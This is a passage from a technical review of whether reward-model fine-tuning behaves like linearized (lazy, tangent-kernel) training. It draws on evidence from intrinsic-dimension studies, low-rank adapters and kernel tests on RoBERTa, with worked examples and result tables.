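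Morris and colleagues propose that a model has to learn every detail of a worked solution in supervised training, including many that are irrelevant to getting the answer right, while the reward in reinforcement learning carries only a few bits per problem. A human comparison carries at most one bit, so by this reasoning a reward model should also need few directions. But they tested only mathematics problems, and they suspect that Qwen had seen similar ones in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen.

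In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) count the weights in learned low-rank updates instead, because larger models can be hard to train in a fully random subspace. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same problems with solutions in different formats. To reach the same training accuracy with each format, the model needed 1.5 million trained weights when the solutions were short programs and 5.2 billion when they gave only the final answer. It could barely reach that accuracy with the answer-only format. The effect of solution format is a further reason not to treat intrinsic dimension as a fixed property of a model.

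### Preference data

Nobody appears to have published an intrinsic dimension for a language reward model. The closest work is on simulated robots. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained small reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on 60 comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program generated the preferences from the simulator's true reward, using the Bradley-Terry model.

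Training took place in 200 dimensions, usually after a short warm-up in the full weight space. In most versions the subspace came from the main directions of the warm-up run. Random directions did worse in small subspaces but caught up as the dimension grew. Overall, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives, including an ensemble of fully trained networks.

The method updates its estimate with a Kalman filter, which treats the model as linear around its current weights. It makes a new linear approximation after every comparison, whereas the bandit proofs use a single one around θ₀ throughout. Its success therefore doesn't require lazy training. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built from large language models.

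A language reward model has a single output and learns from binary labels, which makes it more like the paraphrase classifiers than like BART. An intrinsic dimension in the hundreds or thousands would not be surprising, but confirming it would not settle whether the model trains lazily.

### Strong nonlinearity along one direction

A subspace limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move or how sharply the network's gradient changes along the way.

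Suppose a reward model has a million weights but its score depends only on their sum S:

f(x) = sin(xS)

Here x is a single number that describes a response, and S starts at zero. Almost any random direction in weight space changes S, so training one number is enough and the intrinsic dimension is 1.

Suppose we now train the model on comparisons between a response with x = 0.5 and one with x = 0, whose true rewards are 0.997 and 0. Gradient descent raises S from 0 to 3, at which point the network's score for x = 0.5 is sin(1.5) = 0.997. The first-order expansion around the starting weights is xS, which gives 1.5 for the same response. For a new response with x = 1, the trained network's score is sin(3) = 0.14 and the expansion's is 3. The network therefore ranks x = 0.5 above x = 1, and the expansion reverses that order. The gradient at x = 1 has also changed sign. Training was therefore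 not lazy at all, even though it used only one direction.

In ordinary training, each of the million weights would have to move by 0.000003, a total distance of 0.003. Along a single random direction, the weights would typically have to move a total distance of about 3, a thousand times as far, because a random direction barely overlaps with the one that changes S most efficiently.

The same thing happens in a network that is linear. The projection of a tangent-feature vector onto a random d-dimensional subspace has only about √(d/D) of the vector's length. Changing a score by a given amount inside the subspace therefore takes an update about √(D/d) times as long as the shortest one in the full space. For RoBERTa-Large with 322 directions, the factor is about 1,050. Such long updates make nonlinearity more likely, but the network may curve much less along random directions than along the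 ones ordinary training uses. Even a direct test of linearity on a subspace run would therefore be weak evidence about an ordinary run.

### What lazy training predicts

Lazy training does predict a low intrinsic dimension if the tangent kernel of the comparisons has only a few large eigenvalues. If k eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, only k combinations of the weights have much effect on the fit. Training along slightly more than k random directions can then set all k combinations, as in the problem with ten sums.

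Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, turn this into a formula. They approximate the loss around a solution by a quadratic function. Let hᵢ be the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, R the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε the excess loss that still counts as success. A cautious estimate of the dimension needed is

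d ≈ Σ hᵢR²/(hᵢR² + 2ε)

Each eigenvalue hᵢ adds almost 1 if hᵢR² is far above 2ε and almost 0 if it is far below. In lazy training with the Bradley-Terry loss, the nonzero hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix of the comparisons, with each comparison weighted by the slope of the logistic function.

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial quadratic problems, which are equivalent to fitting a linear model by least squares. When the eigenvalues fell as 1/i², half of the random subspaces succeeded at 14 dimensions out of 4,096. When they fell as 1/i, the same success rate required 686 dimensions out of 1,024. Turning the solution towards the steepest direction of the loss also changed the required dimension by a factor of up to 37, even with the eigenvalues and the distance to the solution held fixed.

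All of these problems are exactly linear, yet the required dimension ranges from 0.3 to 67 per cent of the weights. So neither BART's high intrinsic dimension nor RoBERTa's low one proves whether the model's training was lazy.

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a very small BERT, with 413,314 trainable weights, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Half of the runs came close to the training loss of full fine-tuning at about 1,800 dimensions with a Gaussian projection and 2,600 with a Hadamard projection. The researchers warn against extending this result to large language models.

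### Intrinsic dimension and effective dimension

The effective dimension in the regret bounds has a similar name and also depends on eigenvalues, but it measures something else. The log-determinant that defines it, written with the eigenvalues μᵢ of the kernel matrix H′, is

d̃ = Σ log(1 + κμᵢ/λ)

In the formula of Cheng and colleagues, an eigenvalue adds at most 1, but its contribution to d̃ keeps growing with its size, and so with the amount of data. In the earlier example with ten perpendicular directions, d̃ is about 47 with 1,000 comparisons in each direction and would be about 93 with 100,000. The intrinsic dimension of a linear model on the same data is at most 10 in both cases.

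Computing d̃ for given values of κ and λ requires only the starting gradients and the list of options, whereas measuring the intrinsic dimension requires preference labels, repeated training runs and a choice of threshold. A model could learn to rank most pairs correctly by training in few directions even if its options differ along thousands of tangent-feature directions, which would make d̃ large.

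RoBERTa's 322 therefore cannot replace d̃ in a regret bound. Even if it could, the bound would be uninformative. With the other quantities as in the worked example, an effective dimension of 322 gives a regret bound of about 950,000 over 10,000 rounds, but the regret over those rounds cannot exceed 20,000.

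## Low-rank adapters for reward models

The random-subspace experiments restricted weight changes to randomly chosen directions. A low-rank adapter also limits training to a few directions, but it learns which ones to use. Developers train many reward models this way, mostly to save memory. The low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning helped motivate the method. The theory predicts that low-rank adapters will work if fine-tuning is nearly linear, but it doesn't support inferring near-linearity from their success.

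### How an adapter works

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is usually far smaller than m or n, and the constant α sets the scale of the update. A starts with random entries and B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, the developer can add the scaled product BA to W₀, which gives an ordinary network of the original size.

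A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 4,096 parameters in each of its two factors, or 65,536 in total, about 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter's update depends on only eight linear combinations of the layer's inputs and changes the output along eight directions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses a typical setup for reward models, with rank r = 32 and scaling parameter α = 32, to train Llama 3 and Mistral models on two datasets of safety preferences.

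### Why a small adapter update can be nonlinear

On an input x, the adapted layer outputs W₀x + (α/r)BAx. This is linear in B if A is fixed and linear in A if B is fixed, but not linear in both together. Let A₀ be the starting value of A. Because B starts at zero, the gradient with respect to A is zero at the start, so the first-order expansion is

W₀x + (α/r)BA₀x

The expansion holds A fixed at A₀, so its error is (α/r)B(A − A₀)x. Scaling B down reduces this error and the learned change in the same proportion. The relative error therefore depends on how far A has moved from A₀, not on the size of BA.

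Suppose A and B are single numbers, α/r is 1, A starts at 0.01 and B starts at 0. Training moves A to 0.03 and B to 0.01. The weight W changes by 0.0003, but the expansion predicts 0.0001, a third of the true value. The adapter is no longer approximately linear in A and B, even though BA is tiny.

An adapter can thus be lazy in two senses. The reward may be nearly linear in the full matrix W around W₀, which makes it nearly linear in the original tangent features however much A moves. It may also be nearly linear in A and B, which also requires that changes in A from its starting value have little effect.

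A probably moves a long way in practice. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the usual initialization of A as uniform with a scale of 1/√n. For n = 4,096, the entries have a standard deviation of about 0.009. With Adam at a learning rate of 2 × 10^−4, an entry would move that far in about 45 steps if every step went in the same direction, or in about 2,000 if the directions were random. Thinking Machines also found that after long supervised runs, B had a larger spectral norm than A. Changes to A hardly affect the output while B is near zero, but they affect it more as B grows.

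### Accuracy compared with full fine-tuning

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google published the most detailed early comparison for reward models in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained PaLM 2 language models of three sizes (S, XS and XXS, from largest to smallest). They attached adapters only to the attention matrices and trained less than 0.1 per cent of the large model's parameters. The data were 42,000 comparisons of responses for harmlessness, about 349,000 training examples of which Reddit answer users preferred, and 92,000 comparisons of summaries. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

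| Model | Training | Harmlessness | Reddit answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Full | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| S | LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| S | LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 |
| S | LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| S | LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 |
| XS | Full | 77.0 | 82.0 | 78.1 |
| XS | LoRA, rank 8 | 76.8 | 82.6 | – |
| XS | LoRA, rank 4 | – | 81.8 | 76.8 |
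| XXS | Full | 73.4 | 80.2 | 75.4 |
| XXS | LoRA, rank 8 | 72.5 | 79.3 | – |
| XXS | LoRA, rank 4 | – | 77.8 | 73.2 |

For harmlessness and summaries, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was 10^−5, while the best rates for LoRA were 2 × 10^−4 and 10^−4, respectively. For the Reddit answers, the best rates ranged from 2 × 10^−5 to 2 × 10^−4 with either method. Sidahmed and colleagues trained the harmlessness and summary models for 5,000 steps with batches of 128, about 15 passes over the harmlessness data, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

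Even rank-1 adapters came within 2.3 points of full fine-tuning on every task, but accuracy did not rise steadily with rank. On harmlessness, rank 8 beat rank 16 by 4.1 points, although a rank-16 adapter can represent every rank-8 update. Noise and tuning therefore probably matter as much here as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Only the smallest model did worse with adapters than with full fine-tuning on every task, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

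Newer comparisons are mixed. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model to rank products by preference, a task close to reward modeling. With the same data and recipe, LoRA scored 78.3, 73.9 and 71.6 on three development sets, and full fine-tuning scored 77.7, 73.0 and 71.0. However, a shared recipe may favour one method, since Thinking Machines found across 14 Llama and Qwen models that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

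*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at classifying whether prompts are safe. One of its models is a language model with a new output layer, built the same way as a reward model. With 4,000 training examples, LoRA reached a balanced accuracy of 73.0 per cent and full fine-tuning 73.7. At the largest training budget, the scores were 78.0 and 80.8. For an encoder, full fine-tuning was ahead at every budget, by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

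Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on instruction-following, worked reasoning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if the rank was high enough and the adapters covered all the layers. In reinforcement learning, rank 1 was enough. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews similar results, including one where adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Both results come from adapters on the model that writes the responses, so they don't directly concern the reward model that scores them.

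Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse in the Thinking Machines experiments, even with a similar number of trainable parameters. Sidahmed and colleagues put adapters only on those matrices, so their results may understate what adapters can do for reward models.

### Ensembles of adapters

Several adapters can share one frozen language model, which reduces the computing resources needed to train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests ensembles of three reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters alone performed poorly. The researchers attributed this to the language model never having learned to predict rewards, so they first fine-tuned all its weights on one set of preferences and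 then trained the adapters on another. After reinforcement learning against the resulting ensemble, the chatbot scored 4.35 on the MT-Bench conversation test, compared with 4.20 for an ensemble that shared all its layers except the last.

Their explanation can't hold for every model, because adapters worked for Sidahmed and colleagues without such a preliminary stage. Still, the starting model seems to matter. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, found that model size and initialization had the largest effects on performance. It concludes that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modeling. An adapter trained from such a model has less to learn, so it could train lazily even if the original reward-model training was far from lazy.

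Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too similar. They tested a 350-million-parameter OPT model on summaries and Llama 2 7B on comparisons of helpfulness. Lazy training would produce similar members if the rank were high enough, because the adapters start from the same language model and have nearly the same kernel. But a good pretrained model could also make different runs give similar scores without lazy training.

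Their remedy is weak evidence that the adapters were not lazy in A and B. They stacked the A matrices of all the members and added a training term that favours rows pointing in different directions. Random rows in a space of thousands of dimensions are already almost perpendicular, so the term would have had almost no effect if A had stayed near its starting value. It improved the uncertainty estimates, which suggests that ordinary training had pulled the A matrices towards shared directions, though the term could have helped in some other way.

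A linear approximation is useful for estimating uncertainty even when training is not lazy. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) trains an adapter normally, then linearizes the reward model around its trained weights and computes a margin of error for each score. Unlike the bandit proofs, this method requires the network to be nearly linear only over the small range of weights that remain plausible after training.

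### Different updates behind similar accuracy

An adapter and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy by changing the model in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. It tests no reward models, only RoBERTa on six classification tasks, Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, and the original LLaMA 7B on instruction-following.

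The researchers looked for "intruder dimensions", singular vectors of the trained matrix that resemble none of the pretrained matrix's singular vectors. Adapters produced many of these among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even when the two methods produced equally accurate RoBERTa models. The intruder dimensions disappeared when the adapter's rank was very high, as in a Llama 2 mathematics run at rank 2,048. When the researchers weakened these dimensions after training, the models recovered some of their original language ability and lost little accuracy on the new task.

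Intruder dimensions don't rule out lazy training. Suppose full fine-tuning would change a layer along one input direction, and an adapter has to produce the same effect with A frozen at random values. Because A confines the update to a random subspace, the shortest update that works is about √(n/r) times as long as in full fine-tuning, or 23 times for n = 4,096 and r = 8. An update of that size is more likely to appear among the strongest directions of the matrix, even if the network is linear in W. If A is trained too, the adapter can align with the useful direction and shorten the update.

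Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer intruder dimensions when they froze A and trained only B. Freezing A would make almost no difference to an adapter that is lazy in A and B, so their adapters were probably not lazy in that sense. The adapters could still have been nearly linear in W.

Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning can also differ in what they learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared them on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 instruction examples or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. The adapters learned less of the new material but kept more of the model's earlier abilities.

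### What lazy training implies for adapters

Malladi and colleagues prove that a LoRA adapter has nearly the same tangent kernel as full fine-tuning if its rank is high enough. Let G be the gradient of the score with respect to W for one response, and G′ the gradient for another. The layer's contribution to the full kernel is the inner product of G and G′. At the start of LoRA training, the gradient with respect to A is zero and the gradient with respect to B is GA₀ᵀ, up to a constant. The adapter's kernel is therefore the inner product of GA₀ᵀ and G′A₀ᵀ. Multiplying by A₀ᵀ is a random projection, and by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a projection onto enough random directions approximately preserves inner products. (Their definition and proof sketch disagree on which factor starts at zero, but the argument works either way.)

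The typical error for one matrix is at most roughly 1/√r of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 35 per cent at rank 8. A model with 32 blocks has 128 attention matrices, and their errors partly cancel when their contributions to the kernel are added up. If the matrices contribute equally, the overall error is about 3 per cent at rank 8 and 9 per cent at rank 1. Even a rank-1 adapter may therefore start with nearly the right kernel.

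This match between the kernels holds at the starting weights of any network, whether or not it trains lazily. It explains the adapter's success only if the kernel also describes training, so Malladi and colleagues restrict the explanation to cases where full fine-tuning is already lazy. They consider the explanation meaningful only for stochastic gradient descent on tasks written as fill-in-the-blank prompts. Reward models usually have a new output layer and train with Adam, so they meet neither condition.

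The argument also treats A as a source of fixed random features. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) lets A train too. The paper assumes the network is linear in W, which makes it quadratic in A and B. The loss is then no longer convex in the trained parameters, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck.

For a network with K outputs and N training examples, they prove two results:

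- Full fine-tuning has an optimal solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. The proof counts degrees of freedom. If a solution has a higher rank, some change to it leaves every prediction the same, and following that change far enough lowers the rank.
- If r(r + 1)/2 > KN, LoRA has no spurious local minima once a tiny random term is added to the loss. Gradient descent that converges then reaches a solution that is very close to optimal.

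A reward model trained on comparisons has K = 1, because each comparison depends on one difference in scores. To meet the theorem's condition, the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons would need a rank of at least 290, and the 10,000 comparisons in the earlier worked example would need 141. Rank 16 covers at most 135 comparisons. The condition is sufficient, so lower ranks may work, but the theorem doesn't explain why ranks of 1 to 16 worked for Sidahmed and colleagues.

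In their language experiments, Jang and colleagues trained a linearized RoBERTa on 32 examples with two outputs, for which the theorem requires a rank of 11. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same loss, and lower ranks took longer. These models were linear by construction, so the experiments tested the optimisation theory, not whether ordinary fine-tuning is lazy. For that assumption, the paper relies on measurements by Malladi and colleagues.

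A reward model trained through an adapter would not fit the bandit theory exactly, even if it were linear in W. Developers often penalise the squared sizes of A and B. Jang and colleagues show that this amounts to penalising the sum of the update's singular values, which favours updates of low rank. The bandit loss penalises the sum of the squares of those singular values. The two penalties generally give different fitted rewards, so the bandit confidence region would have to be rederived.

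### Low-rank updates that change features

An adapter can also succeed because updating the weights in a few directions is enough to change the model's features, as the scaling theory of Yang, Simon and Bernstein implies.

Suppose a layer turns two inputs, x₁ and x₂, into two features, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, and the reward is their product, z₁z₂. Many language models multiply features in a similar way in their feed-forward layers. A rank-1 adapter adds 2x₂ to both features, so the reward becomes

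(x₁ + 2x₂)·3x₂

For a response with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, training raises the reward from −1 to 3. The first-order expansion in W leaves it at −1, because the effects through z₁ and z₂ are +2 and −2 and cancel. A response with both inputs at zero has a reward of 0 before and after training, so the trained model ranks the first response above the second, while the expansion ranks it below. The model is therefore not approximately linear in W, even though the adapter has the lowest possible rank.

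Low-rank adapters may also be sufficient because preference labels contain little information. Thinking Machines notes that a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B already has about 3 million parameters, which is ample capacity for 42,000 labels whether or not the model trains lazily.

An adapter's failure to match full fine-tuning is potentially better evidence about laziness than its success. If full fine-tuning were lazy, an adapter of sufficient rank should come close to matching it, so a persistent gap would count against laziness. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA with large batches had a higher loss than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. The likely explanation is that a product of two matrices trains differently from a single matrix. The gap isn't conclusive, because Adam also rescales the steps differently for an adapter than for the full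 matrix. The poor results of Zhang and colleagues with adapters alone are even weaker evidence, since too low a rank or learning rate could produce them in a perfectly linear model.

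## Direct tests of whether fine-tuned models behave linearly

A direct test of lazy training compares the trained network with its first-order expansion, or the tangent kernel before training with the kernel afterwards. A small weight change or a successful low-rank adapter isn't enough to show that a network trained lazily. Researchers have run both direct comparisons on small language models and found that fine-tuning was close to linear on some tasks, mostly under conditions that an ordinary reward model doesn't meet.

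### A criterion that combines distance and curvature

Chizat and colleagues derive their condition for lazy training from a single small gradient step. The step reduces the loss by some fraction and changes the gradient of the output by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the gradient has changed much. For squared error, this gives the condition mentioned earlier, where the required output change is the distance from the starting outputs to the targets:

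(required output change) × (curvature) / (gradient size)² ≪ 1

A function of one weight shows that a small weight change does not guarantee lazy training. Let f(w) = exp(70(w − 1)), with w starting at 1. The output is 1, the gradient is 70 and the curvature is 4,900. The curvature equals the gradient squared, so the two cancel in the criterion, leaving only the required output change. Training that moves w by one per cent, to 1.01, is not lazy, because it doubles the gradient to 141 and raises the output to 2.01, while the first-order expansion gives 1.70.

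Replacing 70 with 7 gives a function that reaches the same output of 2.01 at w = 1.1. Its gradient also doubles, and its expansion also gives 1.70. The weight moves ten times as far, but the departure from linearity is the same. If the target were 1.01 instead of 2.01, the criterion would be 0.01 for both functions, and both would train lazily.

The Bradley-Terry loss has no target score, but the same argument works for a single comparison whose score gap starts at zero. The loss is then ln 2 and its slope with respect to the gap has magnitude 1/2, so the required output change in the formula is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Whether a reward model meets the criterion therefore depends on the curvature and gradient of its score gaps. The curvature is hard to measure usefully in a transformer, because the formula uses the direction of greatest curvature among billions of parameters, and training may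 never move in that direction.

The criterion is also of little use for long training runs. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues prove that the gap between the real run and the linear run, as a share of the starting error, is at most K² times the criterion, where K is roughly the number of gradient steps at the largest stable step size. After 1,000 steps of that size, the criterion would have to be below one in a million for the bound to guarantee anything. For other losses, their general bound has constants that grow exponentially with training time.

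Their experiments forced image classifiers to train lazily by multiplying the output by ten million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened VGG-11 network scored 89.7 per cent with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with lazy training. A widened ResNet fell from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent. The lazy VGG network classified only 61 per cent of its training images correctly, so part of the problem was optimisation. These networks started from random weights, and a pretrained network may have much better tangent features.

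### Kernel tests on 14 language tasks

Malladi and colleagues ran the best-known tests on a pretrained language model in 2022. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data.

The main experiments had no new output layer. Instead, the researchers turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. After a film review they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They checked for lazy training in three ways:

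- **Kernel performance.** They computed the empirical tangent kernel at the pretrained weights and trained a classifier on it. The kernel "solves" a task if this classifier reaches at least 90 per cent of the performance of fine-tuning.
- **Linearization.** They put the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion around the pretrained weights. The expansion has to recover at least 50 per cent of the improvement that fine-tuning made.
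- **Fixed features.** They computed the kernel again after fine-tuning. The average relative distance between matching entries of the two kernels has to be below 2.

The kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those consistently showed kernel behaviour. The table gives linearization results for seven tasks, with 64 examples per class and the Adam optimiser. The last column is the expansion's improvement over the pretrained model divided by fine-tuning's improvement over it.

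| Task | Pretrained | Expansion | Fine-tuned | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| Film reviews, two classes (MR) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
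| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

The expansion was nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned network on the simplest sentiment tasks, but it missed most of what the network had learned on the last three tasks. With only 16 examples per class, it did worse on MNLI and SNLI than the pretrained model did before fine-tuning. A reward model must judge a response in relation to a prompt, which is more like checking whether a sentence answers a question than like classifying a film review.

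Whether a model trains lazily may also depend on the learning rate, even when the model and data are the same. Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel solved a news classification task, but Adam training on that task did not show kernel behaviour. They suggest that training with a very small learning rate could also have solved the task, but that they chose a larger one, with more complicated dynamics, because they were searching for the best accuracy.

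Adam complicates the theory too. Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel describing Adam early in training multiplies one input's gradient by the signs of the other's. They cite other work finding that no kernel describes late training with Adam and large batches. A network trained with Adam could still be linear in its weights, but it would generally approach a different solution than it would with plain gradient descent.

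### How lenient the thresholds are

Malladi and colleagues set the three thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The 90 per cent threshold is easy to meet when the pretrained model is already good. On product reviews, 90 per cent of the fine-tuned accuracy is 84.3 per cent, and the pretrained model scored 86.2 per cent before any fine-tuning. The kernel scored 93.7 per cent, well above the threshold, so its result on this task is not an artefact of where the threshold was set.

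The linearization test compares accuracy, which depends only on which class scores highest. A linearized reward model could double every score gap and still rank every pair as the real one does, but the bandit theorem also requires the sizes of the gaps to match. Even on the film reviews, where the expansion recovered 93 per cent of the improvement, its outputs may have been quite different from the network's.

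The kernel threshold allows the largest departure from laziness. If the distance is relative to the starting kernel, a value of 2 means that entries changed on average by twice their original size, as they would if every entry tripled. The measured distances were smaller for most tasks. With plain gradient descent and 64 examples per class, they were 0.37 and 0.66 for the two-class film reviews and 0.66 for product reviews. These are still changes of 37 to 66 per cent in a quantity that the infinite-width theory treats as constant, although entries near zero can inflate the average.

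The kernel distance also poorly predicted how well linearization worked. SNLI had a smaller distance than five-class film reviews (0.75 versus 0.97), but its expansion recovered only 26 per cent of the improvement, compared with 65 per cent for the film reviews. This is probably because an average over kernel entries misses changes in the few gradient directions that matter for the task.

The small datasets probably also favour lazy training, because a model that learns from 32 examples doesn't need to change much. Malladi and colleagues also compared the kernel with fine-tuning at 512 examples per class, using plain gradient descent. The next table shows fine-tuning's lead over the kernel in points.

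| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 |

Fine-tuning's advantage over the kernel classifier stayed small for film reviews but grew with more data on the other two tasks. This growth suggests that training becomes less lazy as data accumulate, though the kernel classifier is fitted separately and could fall behind for other reasons. Sidahmed and colleagues used 42,000 harmlessness comparisons for reward models, about 40 times as many examples as in the largest paraphrase set here.

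### Tasks that the pretrained model can almost solve

Malladi and colleagues also offer a theory of when fine-tuning should be lazy. They consider a series of ever wider language models, all pretrained in the same way. They call a task "natural" if, before fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output tends to zero on every example as the width grows. An infinitely wide model would then solve the task perfectly from the prompt alone. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task has both properties of lazy training in the infinite-width limit, given some technical conditions on the network.

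The idea fits the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. A model that already gives nearly the right outputs needs to change them only slightly, so it can reach the targets before its gradient changes much.

A new output layer with random weights rules this out, because its initial scores are unrelated to the task however good the language model is. In a reward model, the initial score gaps are therefore unrelated to people's preferences. If those gaps are near zero, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap is about −1/2 for every comparison, and making the model wider does not bring it closer to zero.

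Noisy labels also prevent human comparisons from forming a natural task in the strict sense, even if the reward model starts with perfect scores. Suppose people choose the better response 88 per cent of the time. A model that predicts this probability exactly has a loss derivative of size 0.12 when the label agrees with the true reward and 0.88 when it does not, and neither value goes to zero as width grows. However, a natural task is a sufficient condition for lazy training, not a necessary one, so a reward model could still train lazily without it.

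The evidence that real tasks are natural is also weak. Malladi and colleagues compared the average derivative in RoBERTa-base (hidden size 768) and RoBERTa-large (hidden size 1,024). The derivative was smaller in RoBERTa-large on four of nine tasks, the same on two and larger on three. RoBERTa-large is also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Their experiments without a prompt are the closest to reward-model training, because they add a new output layer to RoBERTa. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuning beat the kernel by 8 to 11 points on four of the six tasks that they highlight. The largest gap was 16 points, on detecting duplicate questions. With a prompt, the difference on that task was 3 points. The 16-point figure is unreliable by itself, because the kernel's score without a prompt had a standard deviation of 19 points between samples.

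The pattern also holds with more data. At 512 examples per class, fine-tuning was ahead by 20 points on MNLI, 16 on SNLI and 13 on QNLI without a prompt, and by 11, 9 and 6 points with one.

Before these runs, Malladi and colleagues trained the new output layer with the rest of the model frozen, because they expected lazy training to end near its starting point. A reward model with a random output layer starts further from a solution, so its training is likely to be less lazy than that of these classifiers. A developer could bring reward modeling closer to a natural task by asking the language model whether a response is good and computing the reward from its scores for "yes" and "no".

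### The size of the output layer

Training the output layer first can itself make the rest of fine-tuning lazier. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied this two-stage method, in which the first stage is called linear probing. Their analysis splits the tangent kernel into two parts. For a model with one output, it is

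K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ + 1 + vᵀΘ(x, x′)v

Here φ(x) is the transformer's final representation of the text, v holds the weights of the output layer, and the 1 comes from that layer's constant term. The first two terms describe the effect of training only the output layer. The last term describes the effect of changing the transformer, where Θ is the tangent kernel of the representation.

The last term grows with the square of the size of v. A larger output layer turns a small change in the representation into a large change in the score, so the transformer needs to change less. The effect also appears in the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. Multiplying v by 25 multiplies both the gradient and the curvature with respect to the transformer's weights by 25, so the curvature divided by the squared gradient becomes 25 times smaller.

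Linear probing raised the norm of the output layer from 0.78 to 31 on RTE, another task about whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters then changed the average representation by 4.6, compared with 10.6 when training started from a random output layer. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the output layer directly and found that larger norms almost always led to smaller changes in the representation.

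A typical reward model starts at the small end of this range. The random initialization in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives the output layer a norm of about 1, close to the values that Tomihari and Sato report for untrained classifiers. Multiplying the layer by 25 would also multiply the meaningless starting scores by 25, so the developer would have to subtract those scores or train the layer first.

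A large output layer also made predictions on RTE more overconfident in the worst cases. The maximum calibration error was 64 per cent after the two-stage method and 53 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing all the outputs by a suitable constant reduced these errors to 14 and 26 per cent respectively. The score gap in a reward model is supposed to give the log-odds of a person's choice, so this kind of rescaling would matter for any error margin.

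The theory behind the two-stage method assumes lazy training rather than tests it. Tomihari and Sato treat fine-tuning as a single pass in the kernel regime and acknowledge that this may not capture the full dynamics. They also measure the representation φ, which supplies only the output layer's part of the tangent features. A small change in φ suggests lazy training, but the gradients in the layers below could still change.

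### A penalty that keeps the model near its pretrained weights

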